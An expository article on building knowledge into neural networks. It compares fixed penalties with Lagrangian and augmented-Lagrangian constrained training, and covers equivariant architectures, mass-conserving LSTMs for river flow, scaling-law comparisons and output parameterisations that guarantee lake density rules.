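constrained problem: minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε

fixed weighted sum: minimise f(x) + c × g(x)

Here x stands for everything training can adjust, f is usually the label error, g measures the quantity to be limited, and ε is the threshold. The weight c is fixed throughout training. The weighted sum doesn't include ε.

### When a weight can replace a threshold

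Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The answer is x = 1, the allowed point closest to 2. The weighted sum (x − 2)² + cx has its minimum at x = 2 − c/2, so setting the weight c to 2 gives the right answer. Setting c to 1 gives x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and setting c to 3 gives x = 0.5, which is further below the limit than necessary.

A correct weight exists here because both functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below it. Ramirez and colleagues prove that for convex problems, under standard conditions, the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum with the right weight. But the loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters, so the right weight may not exist.

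Their counterexample is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Over this range cos x falls as x grows, so the best x is the largest one allowed, π/6 (about 0.524), where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.866.

The weighted sum is cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative between 0 and π/2 for any c ≥ 0, so the curve is an arch and its lowest point is at one of its ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. With a weight below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. With a weight above 1, it is at 0, where the sine is within the limit but the cosine is the worst possible. At a weight of 1, the two ends tie. No weight puts the minimum at 0.524. A weight of 0.577 makes the slope zero there, but that point is the top of the arch.

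This rules out the plain weighted sum, but not every penalty. The penalty in the lake study was max(0, H), which is zero as long as the rule holds. If the penalty here is c × max(0, sin x − 0.5), any weight c above about 1.73 puts the lowest point at exactly π/6. But with a weight of 2, gradient descent that starts above x = 1.11 moves away from that point, to π/2. A squared penalty, c × max(0, sin x − 0.5)², always leaves the result slightly over the limit, with a sine of 0.531 at a weight of 10 and 0.503 at a weight of 100. A modeller who must use a fixed penalty should at least choose one that is zero whenever the rule holds.

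### How a multiplier enforces a threshold

The Lagrangian method puts the threshold back into the formula and makes the weight a variable:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ × (g(x) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

The variable λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training changes x to lower L and changes λ to raise it. This is called primal–dual training because optimisation theory calls x the primal variable and λ the dual variable.

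1. The multiplier starts at zero, so at first the network learns only to reduce f.
2. After each step, the program measures g(x) − ε, multiplies it by a small number called the dual step-size, and adds the result to λ. The multiplier rises while the network violates the constraint and falls when there is slack, though never below zero.
3. The network's weights take an ordinary gradient step on f + λg, using the current λ.
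4. The process repeats. It can settle in two ways: with g at the threshold and λ steady, or with g below the threshold and λ at zero.

In one test by Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier has to separate two classes of points while keeping its average predicted probability for class 0 at 70% or higher. Without the constraint, the average is about 50%, a violation of 0.2. With a dual step-size of 0.01, the multiplier at first grows by 0.002 per step, and it ends at 1.83 with the average at 70%. With a dual step-size of 0.0001, a violation of 0.2 can add only 0.2 to the multiplier over the 10,000 training steps, and the run ended with the multiplier at that value, far short of the target.

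### Oscillation and the augmented Lagrangian

Because the multiplier adds up past violations, it is often too large by the time the network meets the constraint. It then keeps pushing g down until the slack has reduced it to zero, after which g may rise above the threshold again. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, dealt with this overshoot by resetting the multiplier to zero whenever the constraint held. In their experiments, oscillations died out quickly.

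The plain method doesn't always reach the solution. In the cosine problem, the Lagrangian is an arch for every fixed λ, as the weighted sum was, so x moves away from the solution even when the multiplier is correct. Ramirez and colleagues report that the method either circled the solution or got stuck at an end of the interval.

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds a squared term. For a constraint that should hold with equality, the formula becomes

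f(x) + λ × (g(x) − ε) + (c/2) × (g(x) − ε)²

For an inequality, the squared term acts only when the constraint is violated or close to being violated, and it adds upward curvature around the threshold. At x = π/6 with the correct multiplier, the cosine problem's second derivative is −1.155 without the squared term and −1.155 + 0.75c with it. Once c exceeds about 1.54, the point changes from a local maximum to a local minimum, and gradient descent can settle there. Because the multiplier pushes steadily against the limit, c does not have to grow without bound, as it would with a squared penalty alone.

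Many deep learning researchers instead damp the multiplier λ by adding a correction proportional to the latest change in the violation, so that λ rises more slowly when the violation is already shrinking. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, for equality constraints, this produces the same sequence of network weights as the augmented Lagrangian method if the coefficients and starting values match. For inequality constraints, the sequences differ, but the two methods converge to the same solutions. With damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer to the cosine problem at all eight thresholds they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

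Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that a very large damping coefficient makes the problem ill-conditioned, which slows training. Their equivalence also fails for quasi-Newton optimisers, which gave the most accurate results for physics-informed networks in von Bargen's benchmark. For these optimisers, they recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

### What the tuning experiments found

Even if a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it may take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST digits with the requirement that at most 50% of its connections stay active, and accepted any result within one percentage point of that target. Penalty weights of 0.001 and 1 left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. They then repeatedly bisected the interval between these weights on a logarithmic scale, and five more runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally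 50.5%. At the reported median times, the seven penalised runs take about 57 minutes in total, while the Lagrangian method needs one run of about 8 minutes.

The probability test used the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as dual step sizes for the Lagrangian method. No penalty weight gave the target of 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75%. The Lagrangian method reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. It also classified 84% of the points correctly, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target.

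Runs took 5.2% longer in the probability test (5.68 seconds instead of 5.40) and 1.6% longer in the digit test (8.30 minutes instead of 8.17). With only five runs of each kind, these differences are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, so the overhead is small but the exact percentages are unreliable.

These tests are very small. The probability test used 400 artificial points in a plane and a linear model with three adjustable numbers, and the digit network had roughly 266,000 connections. Both comparisons used the plain weighted sum, and a penalty that switched off at the threshold would probably have needed less tuning. The tests also don't show that the right weight is missing in practice. The bisection search found one, and the final multiplier of 1.83 lies between 1 and 2.15, where Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have succeeded. Only the cosine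 problem, which they constructed for the purpose, has no correct weight. The probability test supports their claim that overshooting a target harms performance, but the digit test hardly does, since accuracy on the training images was at least 99.96% with every weight.

The earlier study by Gallego-Posada and colleagues is better evidence that the method works at a larger scale. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with a separate limit for each of 48 layers. With targets of 50% and 30% of the units active, the results were 50.7% and 31.4%. Tuning 48 penalty weights by trial and error would be impractical. On a smaller image collection, raising the penalty weight over several orders of magnitude had almost no effect, leaving more than 80% of the network active, and then a slightly larger weight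 cut this to under 40%. But a limit on network size depends only on the network's own parameters, whereas a physical law has to hold for the predictions on every input.

### When the constraint comes from knowledge

Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, tested hard constraints and were disappointed. Their network estimated the positions of 17 joints of a walking person from a single picture. Six constraints expressed the body's symmetry, such as the left and right forearms having the same length. A penalty trained with the Adam optimiser gave the best results, closely followed by one of the hard-constraint methods. The hard constraints did not hold exactly even on the training images, and training with them was roughly 10 to 100 times slower.

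Márquez-Neila and colleagues used a more complex solver than the simple multiplier update. At each step, it replaced the constraints with straight-line approximations and solved a huge system of equations to satisfy them all at once. Each picture added six constraints, which made far too many to handle together, so each step used only a small subset, and repairing one subset could break another. They reproduced the erratic behaviour in an artificial problem with 200 slightly incompatible constraints. The result is therefore stronger evidence against their solver than against constraints in general.

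Newer methods still have difficulty with large numbers of constraints. Multipliers add almost no overhead when there is one per rule or layer. But in *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026), each boundary point needed its own multiplier, which increased training time and memory use. The paper advises being selective about which conditions to enforce this way.

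The most careful recent comparison on measured data is by Pavšek, Rittig and Mitsos (2026), in *A systematic comparison of hard- and soft-constrained physics-informed molecular machine learning*. Their networks predicted four properties of 879 substances: vapour pressure, the molar volumes of the vapour and the liquid, and the heat needed for evaporation. An exact law of thermodynamics, the Clapeyron equation, ties the four together:

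heat of evaporation = (rate of change of vapour pressure with temperature) × temperature × (vapour volume − liquid volume)

They compared a fixed penalty, an augmented Lagrangian, and a network that predicts three of the properties and calculates the fourth from the equation. They trained each one from ten random starting points and tested it on substances that were not in the training data. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs.

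| Method | Violation of the equation | Error in heat of evaporation (log₁₀ scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.0069 ± 0.0051 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.0035 ± 0.0026 | 0.12 ± 0.03 |
| Equation built in | About 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.40 ± 0.58 |

The augmented Lagrangian halved the average violation with about the same accuracy, and needed 27 passes through the data instead of 40. Pavšek and colleagues conclude that the augmented Lagrangian is always preferable to a fixed penalty. This conclusion is too strong for one dataset on which both violation figures vary widely from run to run. The two networks also used different activation functions, the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output. And because the constraint entered as a squared error, which is never negative, the multiplier could only rise, so the method was in effect a penalty with a growing weight, which may be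 all the task required.

Models with the equation built in were far more consistent with it, but three of the ten runs predicted the heat of evaporation very poorly. The other seven matched the penalty methods. Pavšek and colleagues expect the violations left by the augmented Lagrangian to be acceptable in most applications.

Most other recent comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method, so their penalty baselines deserve some suspicion. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) varied the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 on a model of a distillation process. The weight with the lowest prediction error left an average violation of 0.205, only slightly below the 0.239 of a network with no penalty. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) tried 30 weights, and the violation stayed orders of magnitude above that of a projection layer, which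 moves each output to a point that satisfies the constraint. *AdamFLIP* (2026) treats the differential equation and its boundary conditions as constraints and reports better solutions than both ordinary penalties and earlier constrained optimisers. In contrast, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) warns that augmented Lagrangian training can be sensitive to when each round stops. With a fixed amount of computation, it may satisfy the constraints but fit the data less well.

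### The case for penalties

Many quantities have no natural threshold. Nobody knows how large a network's weights may be, for example, yet penalising large ones is useful. Equations that are only approximately true have the same problem. A modeller who requires a lake model to satisfy a simplified heat balance within some tolerance has to invent that tolerance, which is no better founded than an invented penalty weight. If the constraint is stricter than reality allows, its multiplier keeps rising while the fit to the measurements gets worse. Ramirez and colleagues see a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful warning that the constraint can't be met, but it only helps if someone monitors the multiplier. A moderate penalty allows the compromise that Karpatne and colleagues recommend for approximate equations.

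Penalties are also simpler, because there is one loss to minimise and every standard optimiser and training schedule still applies. Using a multiplier means also choosing a dual step size and sometimes a damping coefficient. The program estimates g from a small batch of examples, so the multiplier responds to noise as well as to real violations. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no widely accepted method for training under constraints and no algorithm whose guarantees cover the general case. If a few trial runs with a penalty give an acceptable model, there is little reason to take on these difficulties.

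Finally, a "true" constraint in training holds, at best, for the data on which the program measured it, and the finished network may break it on new inputs. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that penalties have the same weakness. They are right, but this shared weakness removes much of the reason to prefer a constraint when every prediction must comply. The 70% requirement also applied to an average, which can be right even when many individual cases are wrong.

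The remaining argument for constraints is mostly about clarity and tuning. A regulator or a lake scientist can discuss a threshold, and the model is trained directly to meet it. With a weighted sum, someone can loosen a requirement just by lowering a weight, and there is no stated threshold to reveal the change. A disciplined team can avoid this by writing down a threshold and checking the trained model against it, but then has to retrain until the model passes.

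### Choosing a method

Ramirez and colleagues would first ask whether the quantity is a requirement or a preference. A preference, such as agreement with a rough simulator, can be traded against accuracy and belongs in a penalty. A requirement, such as the density rule for lakes, should be a constraint because it has a meaningful limit that must hold even if breaking it would improve accuracy.

When a rule is a requirement, it is better to enforce it directly than to train the model towards it if a formula can produce only valid outputs or a quick calculation can move any output to a valid one. If the rule concerns individual outputs, enforcing it this way also ensures that it holds for new inputs.

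Without such structure, the choice depends on the size of the model. For small models, Ramirez and colleagues suggest classical solvers such as sequential quadratic programming, which solves a simplified version of the whole constrained problem at every step. These solvers need few steps, but each takes a lot of computation. The 2017 pose experiment used a similar solver and shows how that computation grows with a deep network. For large networks, they recommend the plain Lagrangian method, with damping if it oscillates. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for training language models on human feedback, uses a multiplier to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of their harmfulness below a limit.

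## Symmetry and conservation laws built into the network

Penalties and multipliers don't change the set of functions a network can represent, so the trained network may still break the rule on new inputs. Designers can instead choose an architecture that can represent only functions that obey the rule. The rule then holds for every input and every setting of the weights, including the random initial weights.

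If a rule built into the network is false, the network can't represent the correct function, however much data it is trained on. For example, a network whose output stays the same when an image is turned upside down can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. If the same rule were only imposed as a penalty during training, labelled examples could still outweigh it.

Symmetries and conservation laws are among the few kinds of knowledge that translate directly into a network's architecture. Monotonicity is another, and designers can guarantee it by restricting the signs of some weights.

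### Invariance and equivariance

A symmetry is a transformation of the input whose effect on the right answer is known in advance. Rotating a molecule, for example, leaves its energy the same and rotates the force on each atom along with the molecule. Mathematicians collect such transformations into groups. Applying two members of a group in a row has the same effect as applying a single member, and every member can be undone by a member of the group. The rotations of a square by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group, and so do all the rotations of three-dimensional space.

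Let g·x stand for the result of applying the transformation g to x. Then, for every g in the group and every input x:

invariance: f(g·x) = f(x)

equivariance: f(g·x) = g·f(x)

A model of a molecule's energy should be invariant under rotation, and a model of its forces should be equivariant.

Any function becomes invariant if one averages it over the group. For the four turns of a square, with g as the quarter-turn, the average is

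F(x) = ¼ × [f(x) + f(g·x) + f(g²·x) + f(g³·x)]

Turning the input first only changes the order of the four terms, so F stays the same.

For example, f could take an image of two by two pixels, multiply the pixels by the weights 1, 2, 3 and 6, clockwise from the top left, and add the results. An image with one pixel of brightness 5 and three dark ones then gives 5, 10, 15 or 30, depending on which corner is bright. F, which averages f over the group, gives 15 for all four images. It multiplies every pixel by 3, the mean of the four weights, and adds the results. A designer could get the same result by using a single shared weight from the start.

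In the example, this constraint rules out every weighted sum of the four pixels except multiples of their total brightness. These multiples can't distinguish two bright pixels side by side from two on a diagonal, although no rotation turns one image into the other.

Practical networks avoid this loss by using equivariant layers first and summing only at the end. An unrestricted linear layer from four pixels to four new ones has 16 weights. An equivariant layer has four, because every corner must use the same weights: one for the pixel itself, one for its clockwise neighbour, one for the opposite pixel and one for the anticlockwise neighbour. Suppose each new pixel is the square of the sum of the old pixel and its opposite. If bright pixels have the value 1, the four new pixels add up to 8 for the diagonal pair and 4 for the side-by-side pair. Rotating either image does not change its total.

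Convolutional networks handle shifts of an image by applying the same small set of weights at every position. There are infinitely many rotations in space, so designers can't list them all. They instead use quantities whose behaviour under rotation is known, such as the distances between a molecule's atoms, which don't change, or vectors that turn with the molecule.

### Teaching the symmetry with data instead

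The usual alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on each example in many random orientations, with the correct answer rotated to match. This requires the same knowledge as building an equivariant network, namely that the rotated examples are valid. But augmentation doesn't remove any functions from the hypothesis set, and the network learns the symmetry only approximately.

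*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measures how far networks deviate from rotational symmetry in the plane. On its scale, the best ordinary network had an error of about 0.34, while the equivariant network's error was about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. Making the ordinary network 313 times larger and giving it 16 times as much data did not close the gap. When the training data covered every orientation, augmentation made the ordinary network as accurate as the equivariant one on the task itself.

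An ordinary network's accuracy depends heavily on which orientations its training data covers. In an experiment in *Certified World Models* (2026), the training data contained only a limited range of orientations. The equivariant network's error was at most 1.2 times as large outside that range as inside it. The largest ordinary network, with 56 times as many parameters, was more accurate than the equivariant one inside the range but 10 to 155 times worse outside it. Augmenting the training data with rotations over the full circle also closed this gap. These tests are small, and even the largest ordinary network had only 337,000 parameters, but they separate two benefits of built-in symmetry, accuracy and exactness. Augmentation can match the accuracy if it covers all the orientations that will occur in use, but it does not make the symmetry exact.

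### A memory cell that cannot create or lose water

Conservation laws need a different construction because they require a total to stay the same over time. The best-known example starts from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. Hydrologists use LSTMs to predict a river's flow from the weather over its basin, the area that drains into it. An ordinary LSTM can predict more water in the river than fell as rain.

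*MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) redesigned the network so that each memory cell holds an amount of water. Hydrologists measure water as a depth spread over the whole basin. Suppose two cells hold 20 mm and 5 mm, and 10 mm of rain falls. One step then goes as follows.

1. The network moves water between the cells. It might keep 90% of the first cell's water in place and send 10% to the second, and send 20% of the second cell's water to the first. The cells now hold 18 + 1 = 19 mm and 2 + 4 = 6 mm, still 25 mm in total.
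2. It divides the rain between the cells by fractions that sum to one, say 0.7 and 0.3. This adds 7 mm and 3 mm, so the cells hold 26 mm and 9 mm.
3. It releases a fraction of each cell's water, say 5% and 40%. The outflow is 1.3 + 3.6 = 4.9 mm, and 24.7 mm and 5.4 mm remain.

The 30.1 mm in the cells and the 4.9 mm of outflow add up to 35 mm, which is the original 25 mm plus the rain. In symbols, with c for the stored water, x for the rain and h for the outflow:

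m = R·c(old) + i × x

c(new) = (1 − o) × m

h = o × m

The network computes the fractions R, i and o from the basin's temperature, sunlight, humidity and permanent features, and from how the stored water is currently distributed. It passes the numbers for R and i through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to one. Training can therefore change where the water goes but not the total amount. Applying the same argument at every step, Hoedt and colleagues prove that the stored water always equals the initial amount plus all the rain minus all the outflow.

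Real basins also lose water to evaporation and to the ground, so the hydrological version sets aside some cells whose water never counts as river flow. The predicted flow still can't exceed the water available, but it can fall short of it by any amount.

Building a conservation law into a network works well when the conserved quantity is known exactly. In one test, an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving network had to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100. When Hoedt and colleagues lengthened the sequence to 1,000, the LSTM's mean squared error rose from 0.008 to 0.727, while the mass-conserving network's rose only from 0.004 to 0.009.

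Results were more mixed for rivers. On 447 basins in the United States, the ordinary LSTM had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.763 and the mass-conserving one 0.744. This score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The mass-conserving network did better on the highest 2% of flows, which matter most for flood warnings. It underestimated them by a median of 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary LSTM, a statistically significant but small improvement. Some of its cells also tracked the amount of snow on the ground, although the training data contained no snow measurements.

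### Why a true law may not help with rivers

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that enforcing conservation of mass might harm such models, because the measurements don't balance. The rainfall over a basin is estimated from scattered observations, and some water may enter or leave underground. If the record overstates the rain by a fifth, a model that conserves mass must still account for the extra water, whereas an ordinary LSTM can learn to discount it.

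Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this idea with two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, that disagree about long-term totals. They trained both kinds of LSTM on nine years of data from 531 basins and tested them on the ten years before. They also calibrated SAC-SMA separately for each basin. SAC-SMA is a traditional process-based model that also conserves mass, but its equations for how water moves between stores are fixed. The scores below are medians over 530 of the basins, and most are uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02.

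| Model | Conserves mass | Nash–Sutcliffe score, Daymet | Nash–Sutcliffe score, NLDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAC-SMA | Yes | 0.65 | 0.67 |

SAC-SMA predicted far too much flow in the eastern United States when it used Daymet, and Frame and colleagues infer that Daymet overstates the rain there. Yet both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, because they had learned to correct for an error that varied from place to place and could then use the additional information in Daymet.

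Frame and colleagues conclude that errors in the rainfall data explain little of the gap between traditional models and deep learning. The table supports this. Conserving mass lowered the LSTM's score by 0.01 with Daymet and did not lower it with NLDAS, while SAC-SMA scored 0.12 and 0.07 lower than the LSTM. Most of SAC-SMA's disadvantage must therefore come from its other assumptions.

Their other conclusion, that conservation laws are generally harmful for predicting river flow, is less well supported. On a related score, the ordinary LSTM was better in 323 basins and the mass-conserving one in 208 with Daymet, but with NLDAS the mass-conserving network was better in 282 and the ordinary one in 249. A measure of how much information the predictions carry about the observed flow favours the ordinary LSTM with both records (0.40 against 0.37 with Daymet, and 0.39 against 0.37 with NLDAS).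 Strict conservation seems to have brought no gain in accuracy and at most a small loss.

The cells for lost water probably explain why the loss was so small. Surplus rain in the Daymet record can go into them instead of reaching the river. A record that understated the rain would be a harder test, because the network cannot add water missing from the record.

### The argument from scale

A more general objection is that built-in structure becomes unnecessary as models grow. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that building in human knowledge helps for the length of a typical research project, but that methods that use more computation eventually do better as computation gets cheaper. Applied to symmetry, the argument is that a large network with enough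 data will learn about rotation by itself. It will also run faster than an equivariant network, because current processors handle large, plain matrix multiplications better than the specialised operations that equivariant networks use.

To test this, researchers measure how the error falls as the training computation C increases. The relationship often follows a power law:

loss ≈ F / C^γ

An ordinary network can match a symmetric one by using a fixed multiple of the computation if symmetry only lowers F. But if symmetry raises the exponent γ, that multiple grows with scale, so the built-in structure becomes more valuable.

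*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant under rotations, shifts and reflections. Transformers are the general-purpose architecture behind language models, and they let every part of the input draw on every other part. The two models predicted how rigid objects move as they fall and collide, using 400,000 simulated scenes. Objects move differently if a scene is turned on its side while gravity still points down, so to preserve the symmetry, the researchers supplied the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

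With training budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half that of the ordinary one. The curves fitted to the losses were 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant transformer and 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary one, where C is the number of operations. According to these curves, the ordinary transformer needs about 21 times as much computation to match the equivariant one at the bottom of the range and about 9 times as much at the top. This narrowing of the gap may be noise, because the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap almost completely.

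However, the operation count overstates the equivariant transformer's advantage, much of which could disappear when the models are compared by training time. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, and that their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

They also varied the amount of distinct training data at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations. The less data there was, the further the ordinary transformer fell behind. With data augmentation and thousands of training passes, it caught up completely.

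### Molecules and proteins

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much stronger effect from building structure into the network. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms.

| Network | Geometric information it works with | Exponent γ | Loss remaining after ten times the computation |
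|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, as plain numbers | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Finer directional patterns around each atom | 0.403 | 40% |

Here the gap widens with scale, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found better scaling for the more structured networks when they measured training time. They tried to give the unconstrained network the same benefit by penalizing wrong answers on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This multiplied the computation per example by six and left the scaling exponent unchanged. Augmentation didn't raise it either, so in this case discouraging asymmetric functions was clearly not equivalent to removing them.

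Symmetry can't explain most of the differences in the table, though. EGNN respects rotations as eSEN does, yet its exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's. The larger improvements come with richer descriptions of the geometry, and raising the level of directional detail within eSEN also improved its exponent. The unconstrained network may also be a weak example of its kind. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train ordinary transformers stably on this task, so they used a network that passes messages between atoms, and every model had to fit on a single processor with 40 GB of memory.

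The best-known example of the opposite choice is AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used an ordinary one with data augmentation. This shows that a leading scientific model can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but there is no scaling curve like the ones above to show how the choice would turn out with other budgets.

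*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. Most molecular networks, including eSEN, connect each atom only to its neighbours within a fixed distance. Kreiman and colleagues gave a nearly standard language-model transformer the coordinates of all the atoms, without a graph of neighbouring atoms. They trained it on 4 million structures from the same collection that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used, and compared it with a small eSEN model trained on the same data. The test molecules had chemical compositions absent from the training data.

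| | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training computation (operations) | About 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy error (thousandths of an electronvolt, meV) | 129.77 | 117.99 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 13.01 | 18.35 |
| Time for one prediction, 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower than eSEN's, and its force error was 41% higher. Kreiman and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair for energies but overstates the force result. In simulations of ten molecules, however, the transformer reproduced the distances between atoms better than eSEN did, with a larger model trained on more data as the reference. It had also learned to give more weight to nearby atoms, at roughly the range that designers of molecular networks choose by hand.

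The result is stronger evidence against the need for a built-in graph than against the need for knowledge about symmetry. Kreiman and colleagues trained the transformer on randomly rotated molecules, so the data supplied the rotational symmetry. When they rotated a molecule, the predicted forces turned with it almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 (a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°). In its final form, the transformer also treats the atoms as an unordered set, which is an exact built-in symmetry. Brehmer's ordinary transformer treats the parts of its objects the same way. Both teams kept this symmetry, which requires no extra computation, and dropped built-in rotational symmetry, which slows the network.

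Work on both approaches has continued in 2026. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) and *E2Former-V3* (2026) build rotational symmetry into the network, though the latter lists dropping some symmetry constraints among the known ways to reduce computation. Comparisons of the two approaches disagree partly because they hold different things equal. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), a study of turbulence models, matches networks by number of parameters. In Brehmer's experiments, the equivariant transformer did about ten times as many operations per parameter as the ordinary one, so matching by parameters would have given it about ten times the computation for each training example. Kreiman's two models differ greatly in size, with 6 million parameters against a billion, but needed similar amounts of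 training computation.

### Where built-in structure still pays

Brehmer's experiment weakens the usual reason for building in a symmetry, which is that data are scarce. With enough compute for many passes over rotated copies of the training examples, an ordinary network can match the accuracy of one with the symmetry built in. The water balance can't be replaced by extra training examples in this way, because it doesn't specify how to turn one valid example into another.

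Limited computation is a better reason to build in symmetry, at least for the physical systems in these experiments. Brehmer's equivariant transformer did better at every compute budget, and the advantage of Ngo's structured networks grew with the budget. Kreiman's transformer shows that the advantage isn't universal at around 10²⁰ operations. The practical test is accuracy per hour on the available hardware, since a fast implementation of an ordinary network can outweigh a better scaling law.

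Some uses need the rule to hold exactly, however accurate the model is on average. For a symmetry, users can get closer to this by averaging an ordinary network's predictions over rotations, as in the four-pixel example, but each prediction then requires running the network several times. Exactness matters most when a model's output becomes its next input, because small violations can add up over many steps. In Kreiman's simulations, the total energy drifted when a transformer predicted forces directly, and retraining it to compute forces from a predicted energy stopped the drift. Frame and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from conserving water in single basins, but they still consider strict conservation necessary in models of the whole Earth, where a small unexplained loss in each basin could eventually remove all the water from the simulated climate.

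## Choosing outputs that cannot break a rule

A symmetry relates a model's answers for different inputs, but many other rules apply to each answer separately: the shares of a mixture must add up to 1, a concentration can't be negative, and the density of a lake can't decrease with depth. A designer can enforce rules like these by changing only the last steps of the network's calculation. The network can predict another quantity and pass it to a formula that can produce only permitted answers, or it can predict the answer freely and have a final layer adjust it to satisfy the rule. Both methods can make the rule hold for every new input.

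### Predicting a different quantity

The raw output of a network can be any number, so the formula has to turn arbitrary numbers into permitted answers. The exponential e^z is positive whatever z is. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) always lies between 0 and 1, so l + (u − l) × σ(z) always lies between the limits l and u. For shares that must add up to 1, designers use the softmax, which also divides up the rain in the mass-conserving river model:

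sᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The softmax turns raw outputs of 1, 0 and 0 into shares of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. Ideally, such a formula can also produce every permitted answer. The softmax nearly does, but it never gives a share of exactly zero, which matters if some substances are often absent from the mixture.

For the lake, the network can predict the density at the surface and then, for each layer further down, an increase that can't be negative:

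ρ(d) = ρ(d − 1) + max(0, z(d))

Here z(d) is the raw output for layer d. No setting of the weights can make a layer denser than the one below it. For example, if the surface density is 998.62 kilograms per cubic metre and the next two increases are 0.65 and 0.46, the densities are 998.62, 999.27 and 999.73, which correspond to temperatures of about 18 °C, 14 °C and 10 °C.

Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, built such a network for Lake Mendota and for Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia. It is an LSTM that works down the lake layer by layer instead of forward in time. Density alone does not always determine temperature, because water is densest near 4 °C. A density of 999.93, for example, fits both 1 °C and 7 °C. Daw and colleagues therefore trained a few more network layers to predict the temperature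 from the density and the other inputs, so the guarantee covers the densities but not the final temperatures.

They compared this network with an ordinary LSTM and with one trained with a density penalty. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each trained network 100 times, using dropout to switch off a different random part each time. The table gives the results of these individual runs for networks trained on 40% of the data.

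| Network | Error, Mendota (°C) | Error, Falling Creek (°C) | Violation rate, Mendota | Violation rate, Falling Creek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 2.25 | 2.96 | 32% | 28% |
| LSTM with penalty | 2.30 | 2.84 | 34% | 27% |
| Density increases | 2.09 | 2.19 | 1% | 0% |

The penalty hardly reduced the violations here, although it had almost eliminated them in the 2017 lake experiment. Daw and colleagues blame dropout, which disturbs the weights after training has tuned them. That is plausible, but they give no violation rates for the intact networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to dropout. The gain in accuracy also depended on the lake. After the 100 runs were averaged, all three networks had errors of about 1.63 °C on Mendota, but the errors were 2.27, 2.12 and 1.88 °C on Falling Creek.

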